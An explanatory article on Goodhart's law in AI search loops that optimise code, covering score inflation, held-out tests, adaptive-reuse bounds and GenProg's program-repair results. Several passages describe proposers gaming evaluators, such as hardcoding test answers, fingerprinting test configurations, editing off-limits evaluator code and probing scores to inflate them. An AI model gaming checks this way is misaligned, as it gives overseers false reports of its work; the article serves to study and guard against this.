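# Goodhart's law in AI systems that optimise their own components

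## How a search over programs works, and how its score can mislead

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a measure of something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people use the measure as a target. AI researchers apply the law to all automatic optimisers, because the number an optimiser raises is never quite what its users want. The problem now extends to the software that AI systems run on. Language models write new versions of the programs that train language models, run them on graphics processors or turn them into agents. A second program scores each version, and the search keeps those with the best scores. A version's score can rise while its real performance stays flat or falls.

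### The search loop

Suppose an engineer wants a faster sorting function, which puts a list of numbers in order, and uses an automatic search to find one. She supplies a working program and three fixed lists, of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 numbers, for timing every version. The starting program takes 10 milliseconds to sort all three. The proposer, usually a language model, receives the program, its time and a request to make it faster, and writes a changed version. The evaluator, an ordinary program, runs the new version on the three lists and reports the total time. A selection rule keeps or drops the version, and the proposer starts again from whatever the rule has kept. This cycle is the search loop, and a run may repeat it a hundred times or several thousand.

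The total time on the three lists is the proxy score, which the loop optimises. The engineer cares about the function's true performance, meaning how fast and how correctly it sorts the lists its users will give it. She cannot measure that during the search because most of those lists do not exist yet.

The simplest selection rule keeps one program at a time. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, uses it to search for fast graphics code. Each round compares one new program with the current one and keeps whichever scores better. Other loops keep a population of programs. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, a Berkeley study of automated research on computer systems, divide the loop into five parts. One part writes the prompt, another passes it to a language model, and an evaluator scores the resulting program. A store keeps every program with its score,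 and a selector picks which stored programs go into the next prompt. Most of their searches took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars. A population lets the search return to an older idea. However, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, the programs that new ones are based on, and pass its trick on to the rest of the population.

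Cheng and colleagues also note that the evaluator in most such projects runs a simulator instead of the real system. The real code is often too long for a language model to read at once, and a simulation can be orders of magnitude faster. Using a simulator adds another gap between the proxy score and true performance.

### What such loops improve

The method suits small pieces of code that can be scored automatically with little compute, and an AI system contains many of those. Gallego's programs are kernels, which each carry out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU). Cheng and colleagues' tasks include code that spreads work evenly across GPUs for a mixture-of-experts model, a language model built from many specialised sub-networks. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searches for rules for which intermediate results a language model may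 discard from memory as it works. *Progress over Points* (2025) searches over the training code of a language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has worked on code that trains the company's Gemini models.

The last component is the scaffold, the code around a language model that makes it an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scaffold's contents as prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can improve by changing its model's parameters or its scaffold, and according to the paper, changing the scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, improves by changing its scaffold.

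In all these cases, an accepted change can become part of what makes or runs the next candidate, which separates self-improvement from ordinary tuning. A faster kernel shortens the training of the next model, which may then serve as the next proposer. A new scaffold has an effect sooner, because it is used to produce the next proposals. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-evolution more narrowly. It counts changes to the agent but not changes to the program the agent is building, so AlphaEvolve's search over algorithms falls outside its definition. A broader definition also includes kernels and training code, because improvements to them still benefit the proposer, though less directly.

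Either way, a scoring mistake affects more than it would in a finished product. Suppose the engineer's loop uses its own sorting function to rank candidates by score. If the loop accepts a faulty version of that function, it ranks the candidates wrongly, and the next round builds on the wrong parent. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that an update an agent retains may contain a mistaken generalisation as easily as a useful strategy.

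### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years it had broken down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that such relations broke down in most developed countries at the time, and that the worst failure almost always concerned the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He generalised this in what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, writing that a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by those who want to use it for control. The anthropologist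 Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

Several mechanisms can produce such a collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, following Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. All four can affect the sorting function.

In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Suppose the proposer renames a variable, which cannot affect speed. Run times vary because other work competes for the processor, and this run happens to take 9.6 milliseconds instead of 10, so the rule keeps the new version. Among a hundred candidates, the top scorer is probably both rather good and rather lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that any inexact measure has this problem. Garrabrant's post calls it the most benign of the four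 variants, because the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, even though it should be expected to perform less well than its score indicates. But if the loop never times its incumbent again, a false record of 9.6 milliseconds will also make it reject a real improvement to 9.7.

In the extremal variant, a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Hand-written sorting routines that are quick on the three lists are mostly quick on other lists too. But the search arrives at a different kind of routine, which cuts every list into blocks of exactly 100 numbers and has each constant adjusted to lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The total falls to 7 milliseconds. On a list of 1,037 numbers, however, the 37 left over go through an inefficient final step, which makes the routine slower than the starting program. The score used three lengths to represent all lengths,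 and this simplification failed once the search had optimised for those three. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a second route to the same failure, a change of regime. All three lists may fit into the processor's small fast memory, while the speed of sorting a hundred million numbers is limited by traffic to main memory, so a different routine is fastest. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation begins to do harm. They are writing about the training of general-purpose models, where they think the harm could be irreversible. For a sorting function, the engineer can at least find the point afterwards by testing old versions on new lists.

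In the causal variant, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades instead of teaching them. A short running time normally results from efficient sorting. But suppose the proposer writes a routine that recognises each of the three lists by its length and first few numbers, returns a sorted copy stored in its own source code, and returns any other list unchanged. The total running time drops to a tenth of a millisecond, although the routine does no sorting. Cheng and colleagues found a real example in their load-balancing task, where a candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. *Goodhart Taxonomy* holds that this variant cannot arise when one only chooses among algorithms by their results on test inputs, since the choice does not change how an algorithm performs. That seems right for a fixed set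 of algorithms, but it is less reassuring when a proposer reads earlier scores and writes new programs in response.

The adversarial variant needs a second agent with aims of its own. Garrabrant's post regards it as the main mechanism behind the original law. That fits Goodhart's account of 1972 and 1973, since in his view much of the breakdown came from banks competing for deposits in new ways once they were free of controls. Manheim and Garrabrant include here what they call cobra effects, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A proposer told to lower the time on three lists is in the breeders' position. If it writes the stored answers because it opened the evaluator's files and found the lists there, the routine from the previous paragraph becomes an adversarial case, even though its code is the same. *Scaling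 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out of its experiments on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies. *Effective Harness Engineering* (2026) treats agents that can inspect and modify the evaluator as an acute risk. Gallego adds that bad intent is unnecessary, since selection on the score can favour the same programs even when nobody has asked for them.

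### Noise, overfitting and gaming

The four variants sort failures by cause, which is often hard to establish because it may depend on what the proposer had read, or on whether a language model has aims at all. An engineer with a suspicious score mainly needs to know what to repair, so three simpler categories are more useful. The renamed variable is a case of measurement noise, where the score varies between runs and the program is no faster on anything. The routine with blocks of 100 is a case of overfitting, where the gain is real on the tested cases but does not carry over to others. The stored answers are a case of gaming the score, where the gain exists only because of how the evaluator computes the score. Three quick checks tell these apart, and a better sorting method passes all of them.

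| Candidate | Same three lists, timed again | New lists, same lengths | New lists, other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | Gain disappears | No gain | No gain |
| Blocks of 100 | Gain remains | Gain remains | Slower than the start |
| Stored answers | Gain remains | Wrong output | Wrong output |
| Better sorting method | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

Cheng and colleagues recommend reducing noise by taking the median of several measurements on a machine that is running nothing else. These steps don't address overfitting, so they also advise using a more varied set of tests, a separate validation set and a penalty on long programs. They found that some detail in the feedback to the proposer helps the search, but very detailed feedback can encourage overfitting.

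Preventing gaming calls for changes to the evaluator itself. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* inserts its own data and loss function (the formula that measures a model's errors) when it runs a candidate, overriding any that the candidate contains. Cheng and colleagues prefer to restrict the proposer to small edits inside a marked block, so that the code outside stays fixed. However, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that OpenEvolve, a framework that both projects used, does not enforce the marks when it applies such edits, and one of its candidates scored well by changing code that should have been off limits.

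Some programs fall between overfitting and gaming. For example, a routine might check whether the list has exactly 1,000 numbers, run highly tuned code if it does, and otherwise fall back on slow code that nobody has improved. Recognising the tested configuration and treating it differently from all others is called fingerprinting. The routine's output is always correct and its gain on the tested length is real, but it is built around the test. Under Gallego's grading, such programs count as gamed. The exception is a program that has a separate branch for every possible setting and tunes each with equal care, which seems fair, since its users get the performance that the score indicates.

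### Held-out tests

The standard first guard is a held-out test, whose content and results stay hidden from the proposer during the search. The engineer sets aside more lists of various lengths and times the winner on them after the search ends. *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains why this works: the second measure's errors are independent of the first's, so one can optimise on the first and get an unbiased estimate from the second. The luck that helped the renamed variable is unlikely to recur, the blocks of 100 no longer fit, and the stored answers are wrong. A single test thus catches all three, and the engineer need not read the code or guess the trick beforehand. Zhou and colleagues call for the same kind of test for whole agents, comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one on held-out tasks under matched conditions.

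How much the test catches depends on how far the hidden cases differ from the visible ones. Fresh numbers in lists of the same three lengths would expose the stored answers but not the blocks of 100. Maier and colleagues stress that a finite sample never fully matches the situations a system will meet in use, and this applies to held-out samples too.

A flaw that both tests share is worse, because their errors are not independent. If the evaluator times the sort but never checks the output, a routine that returns immediately without doing anything will get the best score on every list, hidden or not. The cache project's evaluator had a similar flaw. It didn't check that the size of the set of entries to keep matched the memory budget, and the search exploited the omission. More test data would not have helped, so the researchers had to add the missing check.

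A poor result on the held-out test does not prove that anything improper happened. Gallego describes real improvements that don't show on the hidden case because the hardware is already at its limit there with both the old program and the new one. He grades these as benign.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Gallego runs it once, on the final program, and returns no part of the result to the proposer. If the engineer dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt, starts a new search and times the new winner on the same hidden lists, she has carried information from those lists into the search. Testing later candidates on data whose earlier results shaped them is adaptive reuse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same leak in language model development, where repeated evaluation fits a model to a benchmark that was never in its training data.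 It recommends keeping a private test set and regularly refreshing benchmarks with new examples. If the engineer does neither, the hidden lists will, after enough searches, no longer work as a held-out test.

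## How far repeated testing can inflate a score

How much repeated testing can inflate a score depends on the number of candidates, the noise in their scores and how much feedback the proposer gets. In the simplest case, the proposer gets no feedback. All the candidates exist before testing begins, and the engineer picks the one with the highest score.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good versions of an agent on a scale from 0 to 100, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 50 will on average be 2.25 standard errors above zero, so the top version should look about 4.5 points better than it is. With ten versions the inflation would be 3.1 points, and with a thousand it would be 6.5. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions but in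 direct proportion to the standard error. Averaging four runs of each version halves both.

Candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let V be the variance of true performance among the candidates, and σ² the variance of the noise. If true performance and noise are independent and normally distributed, the genuine share of an observed lead over the average candidate is V/(V+σ²). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same share as the limit when selection becomes ever stricter.

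For example, let true performance have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise a standard deviation of 2, so that V is 1 and σ² is 4. Then only a fifth of any lead is real. The top scorer among 50 candidates should score about 5 points above the average but be only about 1 point better. If the engineer averages four runs per candidate, σ² falls to 1 and the real share rises to a half. The winner's lead shrinks to about 3.2 points, but about 1.6 of them are real, so she gets a better program despite the lower score.

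In this case, stricter selection keeps improving the expected result, but the score becomes a poor guide to how the top scorers truly rank. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between score and true performance among the top scorers tends to zero as selection tightens, although extremely slowly.

The formula changes if the errors depend on true performance. If the covariance between the two is c, Majka and El-Mhamdi's share becomes (V+c)/(V+σ²+2c). Their result requires V to be larger than σ², because otherwise the share can be negative. With V at 1, σ² at 4 and c at −1.5, the share is minus a quarter, so selecting for a score one point higher lowers true performance by a quarter of a point, even though every distribution is a bell curve. This could happen with an evaluator that times programs without checking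 their output, because the programs that leave out the most work get the best times.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare but not negligible. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is a power law, where doubling the size of an error divides its probability by roughly the same factor, however large the error is.

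This matters most when selection is strict. Suppose that a candidate's true performance is either 0 (bad) or 1 (good), and that the loop accepts only scores above a threshold. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, a good candidate is 17 times as likely as a bad one to pass a threshold of 3, and about 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. If instead the probability of an error above x is proportional to x^−2.5, the good candidate is 2.8 times as likely to pass at 3, and only 1.3 times as likely at 10. To score above 10, a good candidate needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10, and under this distribution the two are nearly equally common.

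El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the effect of selection when true performance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and scores have independent power-law errors. As selection tightens, the average true performance of the surviving candidates first rises, then falls sharply to the average of candidates picked at random. The fall can begin when the fraction of candidates kept is about as small as the ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of true performance. If score and true performance have a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about half. To keep only the top 1% safely, the engineer would need a correlation of 0.99995.

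These figures are alarming for a search that keeps one program in a thousand, but they assume that true performance has a ceiling. If true performance also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether true performance or the errors have the heavier tail. When the errors have the lighter tail, very high scores are an excellent guide to true performance. In one example where the errors have the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that selection does harm only when it keeps fewer than about one candidate in four million.

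*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the errors are independent of true performance and have a sufficiently heavier tail, strict selection brings true performance back to its unselected average. Strict selection raises true performance without limit if the errors have very light tails and true performance has no upper bound.

If the errors are not independent of true performance, picking the highest score can be worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true performance, but have heavier tails where performance is worse. As selection gets stricter, the expected true performance of the selected candidates falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, in which true performance cannot go below zero and selection drives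 it to zero.

Program search could plausibly resemble these cases. Hardware limits how fast a correct program can run, and therefore how far wrong its score can be, but this limit doesn't apply to a program that skips the work. If the score is the old running time divided by the new one, the sorting routine with stored answers gets a hundredfold speed-up.

Kwa and colleagues note that a score with an upper limit prevents the collapse they describe. Gallego's score has such a limit because he measures each kernel's speed as a fraction of what the hardware could sustain. The limit stops one absurdly high score from dwarfing all others, but a program can still reach it by cheating.

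Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They used each reward model to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, but this is only indirect evidence about the errors, and little evidence about evaluators that run programs. Maier and colleagues also point out that the results on when selection becomes harmful cover specific families of distributions. Engineers can still treat those results as a reason to check extreme scores by hand.

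### How feedback adds to the inflation

Repeated testing can inflate a score much faster when a search loop uses earlier scores to generate new candidates than when the candidates are fixed in advance.

In a hypothetical contest, 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels come from coin tosses, so nobody can predict new ones better than half the time. If an entrant submits 100 random lists of guesses, the best should score about 54% through selection on noise. She can score higher by reversing every list that scored below 50% and then taking the majority answer for each label. This final entry should score about 60%, because it combines the small amount of information that each score gave about the hidden labels. It is still no better than a coin toss on new labels.

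With N test cases and k candidates fixed in advance, the error in the best score grows roughly as √(ln k/N). If candidates are instead chosen using earlier scores on the same test cases, the error can grow as √(k/N). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by 10. Blum and Hardt observe in *The Ladder* (2015) that the faster rate applies to public leaderboards like those on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests.

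Two algorithms from 2015 slow this growth by restricting what the entrant learns. The first is the reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It uses two data sets: a training set that the analyst sees in full and a holdout set that she can access only through the algorithm. The procedure, called Thresholdout, works as follows.

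1. Choose a tolerance, say 0.03, and add random noise to it to get a threshold. Set a budget for the number of times the holdout set may correct the analyst.
2. For each candidate she submits, compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold, give or take some fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise return the holdout average plus noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
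5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

If a candidate scores 0.83 in training and 0.82 on the holdout set, the analyst will probably get back the training score, 0.83, which tells her only that the two scores are close. If it scores 0.90 and 0.84, she will probably get a figure near 0.84 and lose one unit of budget. The proof relies on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. The noise ensures that replacing a single holdout example would hardly change the probabilities of the answers, so she cannot fit later candidates to individual examples.

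Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them overfit the training set. But the constants in the theorem are large. For 1,000 answers accurate to within 0.1, with a budget of 10 corrections and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples. The method may well work with fewer, since proofs of this kind allow for the worst possible analyst. Still, an evaluator that times a program on a handful of inputs can't rely on the guarantee.

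Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler and suits a contest, where only the best result so far matters. It stores the lowest error rate it has published and a step size, say 0.01. It computes each new entry's error rate on the hidden data. If this is lower than the published figure by more than the step size, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step size and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. With a published best of 0.20, an entry at 0.195 receives 0.20, and the entrant cannot tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. An entry at 0.187 receives 0.19.

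If a leaderboard publishes a new error rate only when it is at least 0.01 lower than the last, it can do so only about a hundred times, so even a very long contest reveals little about the hidden cases. Blum and Hardt use this to bound the error in the published score. Their bound grows as the cube root of ln(k)/N, where k is the number of entries and N the number of hidden cases. For 10,000 entries and 10,000 hidden cases, leaving out constant factors, the bound is about 0.1. The corresponding figure for ordinary leaderboards is 1, the whole range of the score. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that needs no preset step size and publishes a new figure only when the improvement is statistically significant.

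The Ladder's guarantee weakens if an entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel searches that share an evaluator and pool their results weaken the guarantee in much the same way.

Like the Ladder, a loop that keeps one program at a time only has to check whether a candidate beats the current one, but it usually lacks the Ladder's minimum step and restriction on feedback. A minimum improvement of 5% would have rejected the candidate with the renamed variable, which measured 4% faster by luck. It would also reject real improvements of 3%, which would slow a search that advances by many small gains.

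### Counting the bits of feedback

Gallego applies the same reasoning to search loops and measures feedback in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the new program beat the old one. Suppose the evaluator draws N test instances independently from the conditions in which people will use the program. Each instance yields a score within a range B, and a program's measured score is its average over the N instances. Its true performance is its average score over all the conditions of use.

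Let k be the total number of bits that the proposer receives, and β the failure probability that the engineer will accept. With probability at least 1−β, no program in the search has a measured score that exceeds its true performance by more than

r = B·√(((k+1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2N)).

The proof has three steps. The first is to draw every path the search could take as a tree. Once the proposer's random choices are fixed, its first program is fixed too. A yes leads to one second program and a no to another, each of these leads to two more, and so on. Ten yes-or-no answers allow for 1,023 programs, or 1,024 with the starting program. In general, the tree holds at most 2 to the power k+1 programs. A real search follows only one path, but the whole tree is fixed before the evaluator draws any test instance.

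That removes the difficulty with adaptive reuse, because each program in the tree is independent of the test. The second step can then use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages. For a single program, the probability that the measured score exceeds true performance by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). The third step uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Allowing each program a failure probability of β/2^(k+1) keeps the total below β, and solving for r gives the formula.

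Gallego's worked example is a search of 10 rounds with one bit per round, three test configurations and a β of 5%. The square root in the formula comes to 1.33, so the bound on the score's error is 1.33B. This bound is uninformative because no score can be wrong by more than B. The evaluator would need about 530 configurations to lower the bound to 0.1B for the same search.

Most evaluators also return more than one bit. Gallego's evaluator returns a speed for each configuration, which he counts as 64 bits per number, or 1,920 bits over the 10 rounds. By that count, the requirement rises to about 67,000 configurations. Cheng and colleagues found that some detail in the feedback helps the search, but every extra bit weakens what the evaluator can certify about the result.

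Three configurations would be too few even without feedback. With a sample that small, Hoeffding's inequality would certify the score of a single, untuned program only to within 0.71B. The formula also holds only if the instances are drawn at random from real use, so it would not apply to configurations that an engineer chose by hand, even if there were five hundred of them.

The bound covers the worst possible proposer, so a score with a vacuous certificate may still be right, but the score alone cannot establish that it is.

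### Programs that can recognise the test

A better proof cannot, in general, give a much tighter certificate. Gallego shows this by constructing a proposer that inflates its score at nearly the rate the bound allows. The construction needs one assumption, which he calls richness. A program must be able to split test instances into m equally likely groups, and to perform better or worse than a baseline in each group by an amount δ of the proposer's choosing. For example, a sorting function could group lists by the remainder when their length is divided by 12, then run a fast method for some remainders and a slow one for others.

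The proposer divides the groups into pairs. For the first pair, it submits a program that is better than the baseline in group 1 and worse in group 2, and asks whether this program beats the baseline. The answer reveals which of the two groups appears more often in the test. The proposer repeats this for every pair, using m/2 questions in total, then writes a final program that is better in the more frequent group of each pair and worse in the other. All groups are equally common in real use, so the gains and losses cancel and the final program is exactly as good as the baseline. On the test, it scores higher than the baseline by at least (δ/8)·√(m/N) on average.

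With 48 test instances and 12 groups, the proposer needs only six bits. When δ is at its maximum, half the score range, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points on a scale of 100. In Gallego's simulation it was 14 points. The number of bits is half the number of groups, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), as in the upper bound. The two bounds differ only by constant factors, so no analysis can improve on this rate while programs can recognise instances in this way. Gallego checked the steps of both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, taking two classical inequalities as given.

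Test cases are often easy to recognise in real evaluators. A graphics kernel has to receive the size of its input and similar settings to run, so adding a branch that tests for a particular size takes almost no extra work. Recognition is even easier when the evaluator uses a small fixed set of configurations, because the proposer does not have to work out which groups are frequent.

This kind of attack fails if a program cannot list the values that the test might use. Gallego proves that if no single value has a probability above p and each program names at most L values in its code, the average inflation is at most 2δL·√(p/N). He compares two ways of testing code for Kyber, an encryption standard. The first varies the modulus, the number at which counting starts again from zero in Kyber's arithmetic. Published standards use only a handful of moduli, so a program can contain a branch for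 each. The second varies the size of the input over about 100,000 possible values, so a guess will almost never be right. With 2,048 test instances and 128 named values, the average inflation in the second test is at most 0.018δ. The simulated attack reached about 0.14δ when the proposer could list the values.

Gallego acknowledges that a program can get around this protection by dividing sizes into ranges and treating each range differently, instead of naming individual sizes. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that used ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that named single values. The theorem also doesn't cover a method that happens to suit the tested data, like the sorting routine with blocks of 100. Drawing test values from a large space defeats memorised answers and branches that name single values, but to detect the other two problems,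 the engineer still needs a test on new data that measures speed as well as correctness.

### What happened to ImageNet and Kaggle

The theory describes how much a score could be inflated under the worst proposer. Two studies from 2019 examined test sets that human researchers had reused for years and found much less inflation.

For most of a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, and found drops of 3 to 15 points.

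Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that reuse of the test did not explain the drop. If researchers had adapted their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. The old test overstated the classifiers' accuracy but was a good guide to which ones were better. This is reassuring for a search loop, which mainly needs to rank its candidates correctly.

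In Kaggle contests, entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while the contest runs, but a second, hidden data set decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Four years earlier, Blum and Hardt had seen the same in one contest, where the public leaderboard's errors mostly stayed within ordinary statistical variation.

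These results are evidence against treating the worst case as a forecast, but there are good reasons to doubt that they carry over to program search. The first is the size of the test. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so Gallego's formula would still guarantee a score on it to within about 0.08B after 1,000 bits of feedback, whereas ten bits are too many for a test with three configurations.

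The candidates also differ. An image classifier receives only a picture, so its designers had no simple way to make it treat the test pictures differently from others, whereas a program can read its settings and change its behaviour accordingly. Kaggle's entrants knew that a second data set would decide the prizes, so fitting the public leaderboard would only have hurt them. A search loop has no such deterrent unless its selection rule includes a similar penalty.

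Gallego's 2026 experiments give some direct evidence on program search. In his searches for faster kernels, 16 of 53 apparent improvements failed to carry over to a hidden configuration, although he judged two of the 16 to be harmless. That is a far worse record than ImageNet's or Kaggle's. But the searches ran for only 10 to 15 rounds on three fixed configurations, and the hidden one was deliberately different. The failures therefore show how easily a search can tune programs to a few known cases, but not how quickly a large, randomly drawn test would become unreliable under the same kind of search.

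## Test suites as the score, from program repair to coding agents

Automated program repair systems searched for code changes, using test suites as the score, for years before language models could write the candidates. A test suite is a collection of small checks, each of which runs a program and compares the result with what the developers expect. A repair system starts from a program that fails at least one test because of a bug, and changes the code until all the tests pass. The proxy score is the number of tests passed, while true performance is whether the program does what its developers want, including in situations that no test covers.

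### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg, the best-known early system, makes random edits, whereas later loops use a language model to make them. Each candidate is a patch, a short list of changes to the faulty program. GenProg picks a statement that the failing tests run, then deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. It copies the statements it adds from elsewhere in the same program and never writes new code. Patches that pass more tests are more likely to become parents of new patches, and the tests that failed at the start count double. The search ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

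In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported repairing 55 of the bugs, at an average cost of $7.32 each in rented computing time.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave correct output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program had ended normally. For each of the other 18 bugs, at least one patch passed when the tests were run properly. Only two of the 105 bugs had a correct patch.

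Of 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests, 104 had the same effect as removing functionality, for example by cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. Removing the code that misbehaves can be enough to pass the failing test, and if no other test needs that code, the patch gets a perfect score. Some of these patches removed safety checks and opened new security holes.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to find out how much the more elaborate searches had added. They compared it with GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE.

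| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a patch that really passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others by either standard. Evidently, a patch could score as well by removing functionality as by repairing it, and researchers had spent several years developing better search methods to raise that score.

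The patches that passed only because a script ignored the output are a clear case of gaming the score. The deletions are closer to overfitting, because the output on the tested cases is correct. GenProg's edits are random, so the proposer's intentions can't explain either result. This supports Gallego's view that selection on a flawed score is enough, even without intent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an even simpler case from GenProg's early history. The task was to sort a list, but the evaluator checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's solution could pass by returning an empty list.

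Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It found no patches, correct or incorrect. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct repair. A later system's richer set of edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have reached only three of those. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) suggests that more searching would not have helped with the rest. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the bugs had a single failing test. For those bugs, the unpatched program already passed every other test, so a partial repair could not score higher than no repair.

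### A second test suite

Qi and colleagues had to write a new test for many of the wrong patches, which takes skilled labour. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used a method that scales better, holding out a second test suite for every program. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short exercises from a beginners' programming course. Each exercise had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the text of the assignment and one that the researchers built mostly with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to cover every branch of a model solution. GenProg searched for patches using the instructor's suite, and the researchers then tested those patches on the second suite.

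Every patch passed all the tests that had guided the search. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, which the study calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, did about equally well. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both systems were more likely to lower the number of held-out tests passed than to raise it.

One exercise asked for the median of three numbers. A student's nearly correct program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using KLEE's six tests, GenProg produced a patch that usually returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. This is correct for 2, 0 and 1, the only one of the six tests where the second number is smaller than the first, but wrong for 6, 2 and 8, where the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The patched program passed all six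 of KLEE's tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than the student's original.

When Smith and colleagues let the systems see only a quarter or half of the instructor's suite, the patches did worse on the held-out tests. The origin of the tests mattered even more. KLEE's suite covered every branch of the model solution, but patches that GenProg found with it did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches found with the instructor's suite did on KLEE's tests. A tool can generate thousands of inputs, but somebody still has to supply the correct outputs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the unpatched program could sometimes supply these. Tests made this way would protect functions that already work, but they cannot show whether the repair is complete.

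The study found that the students' own final fixes also passed the instructor's tests more reliably than the held-out tests, and the difference between students and repair systems was not statistically significant. The students were novices, but they had read the assignment and presumably meant to solve it, so a drop on held-out tests can come from honest work.

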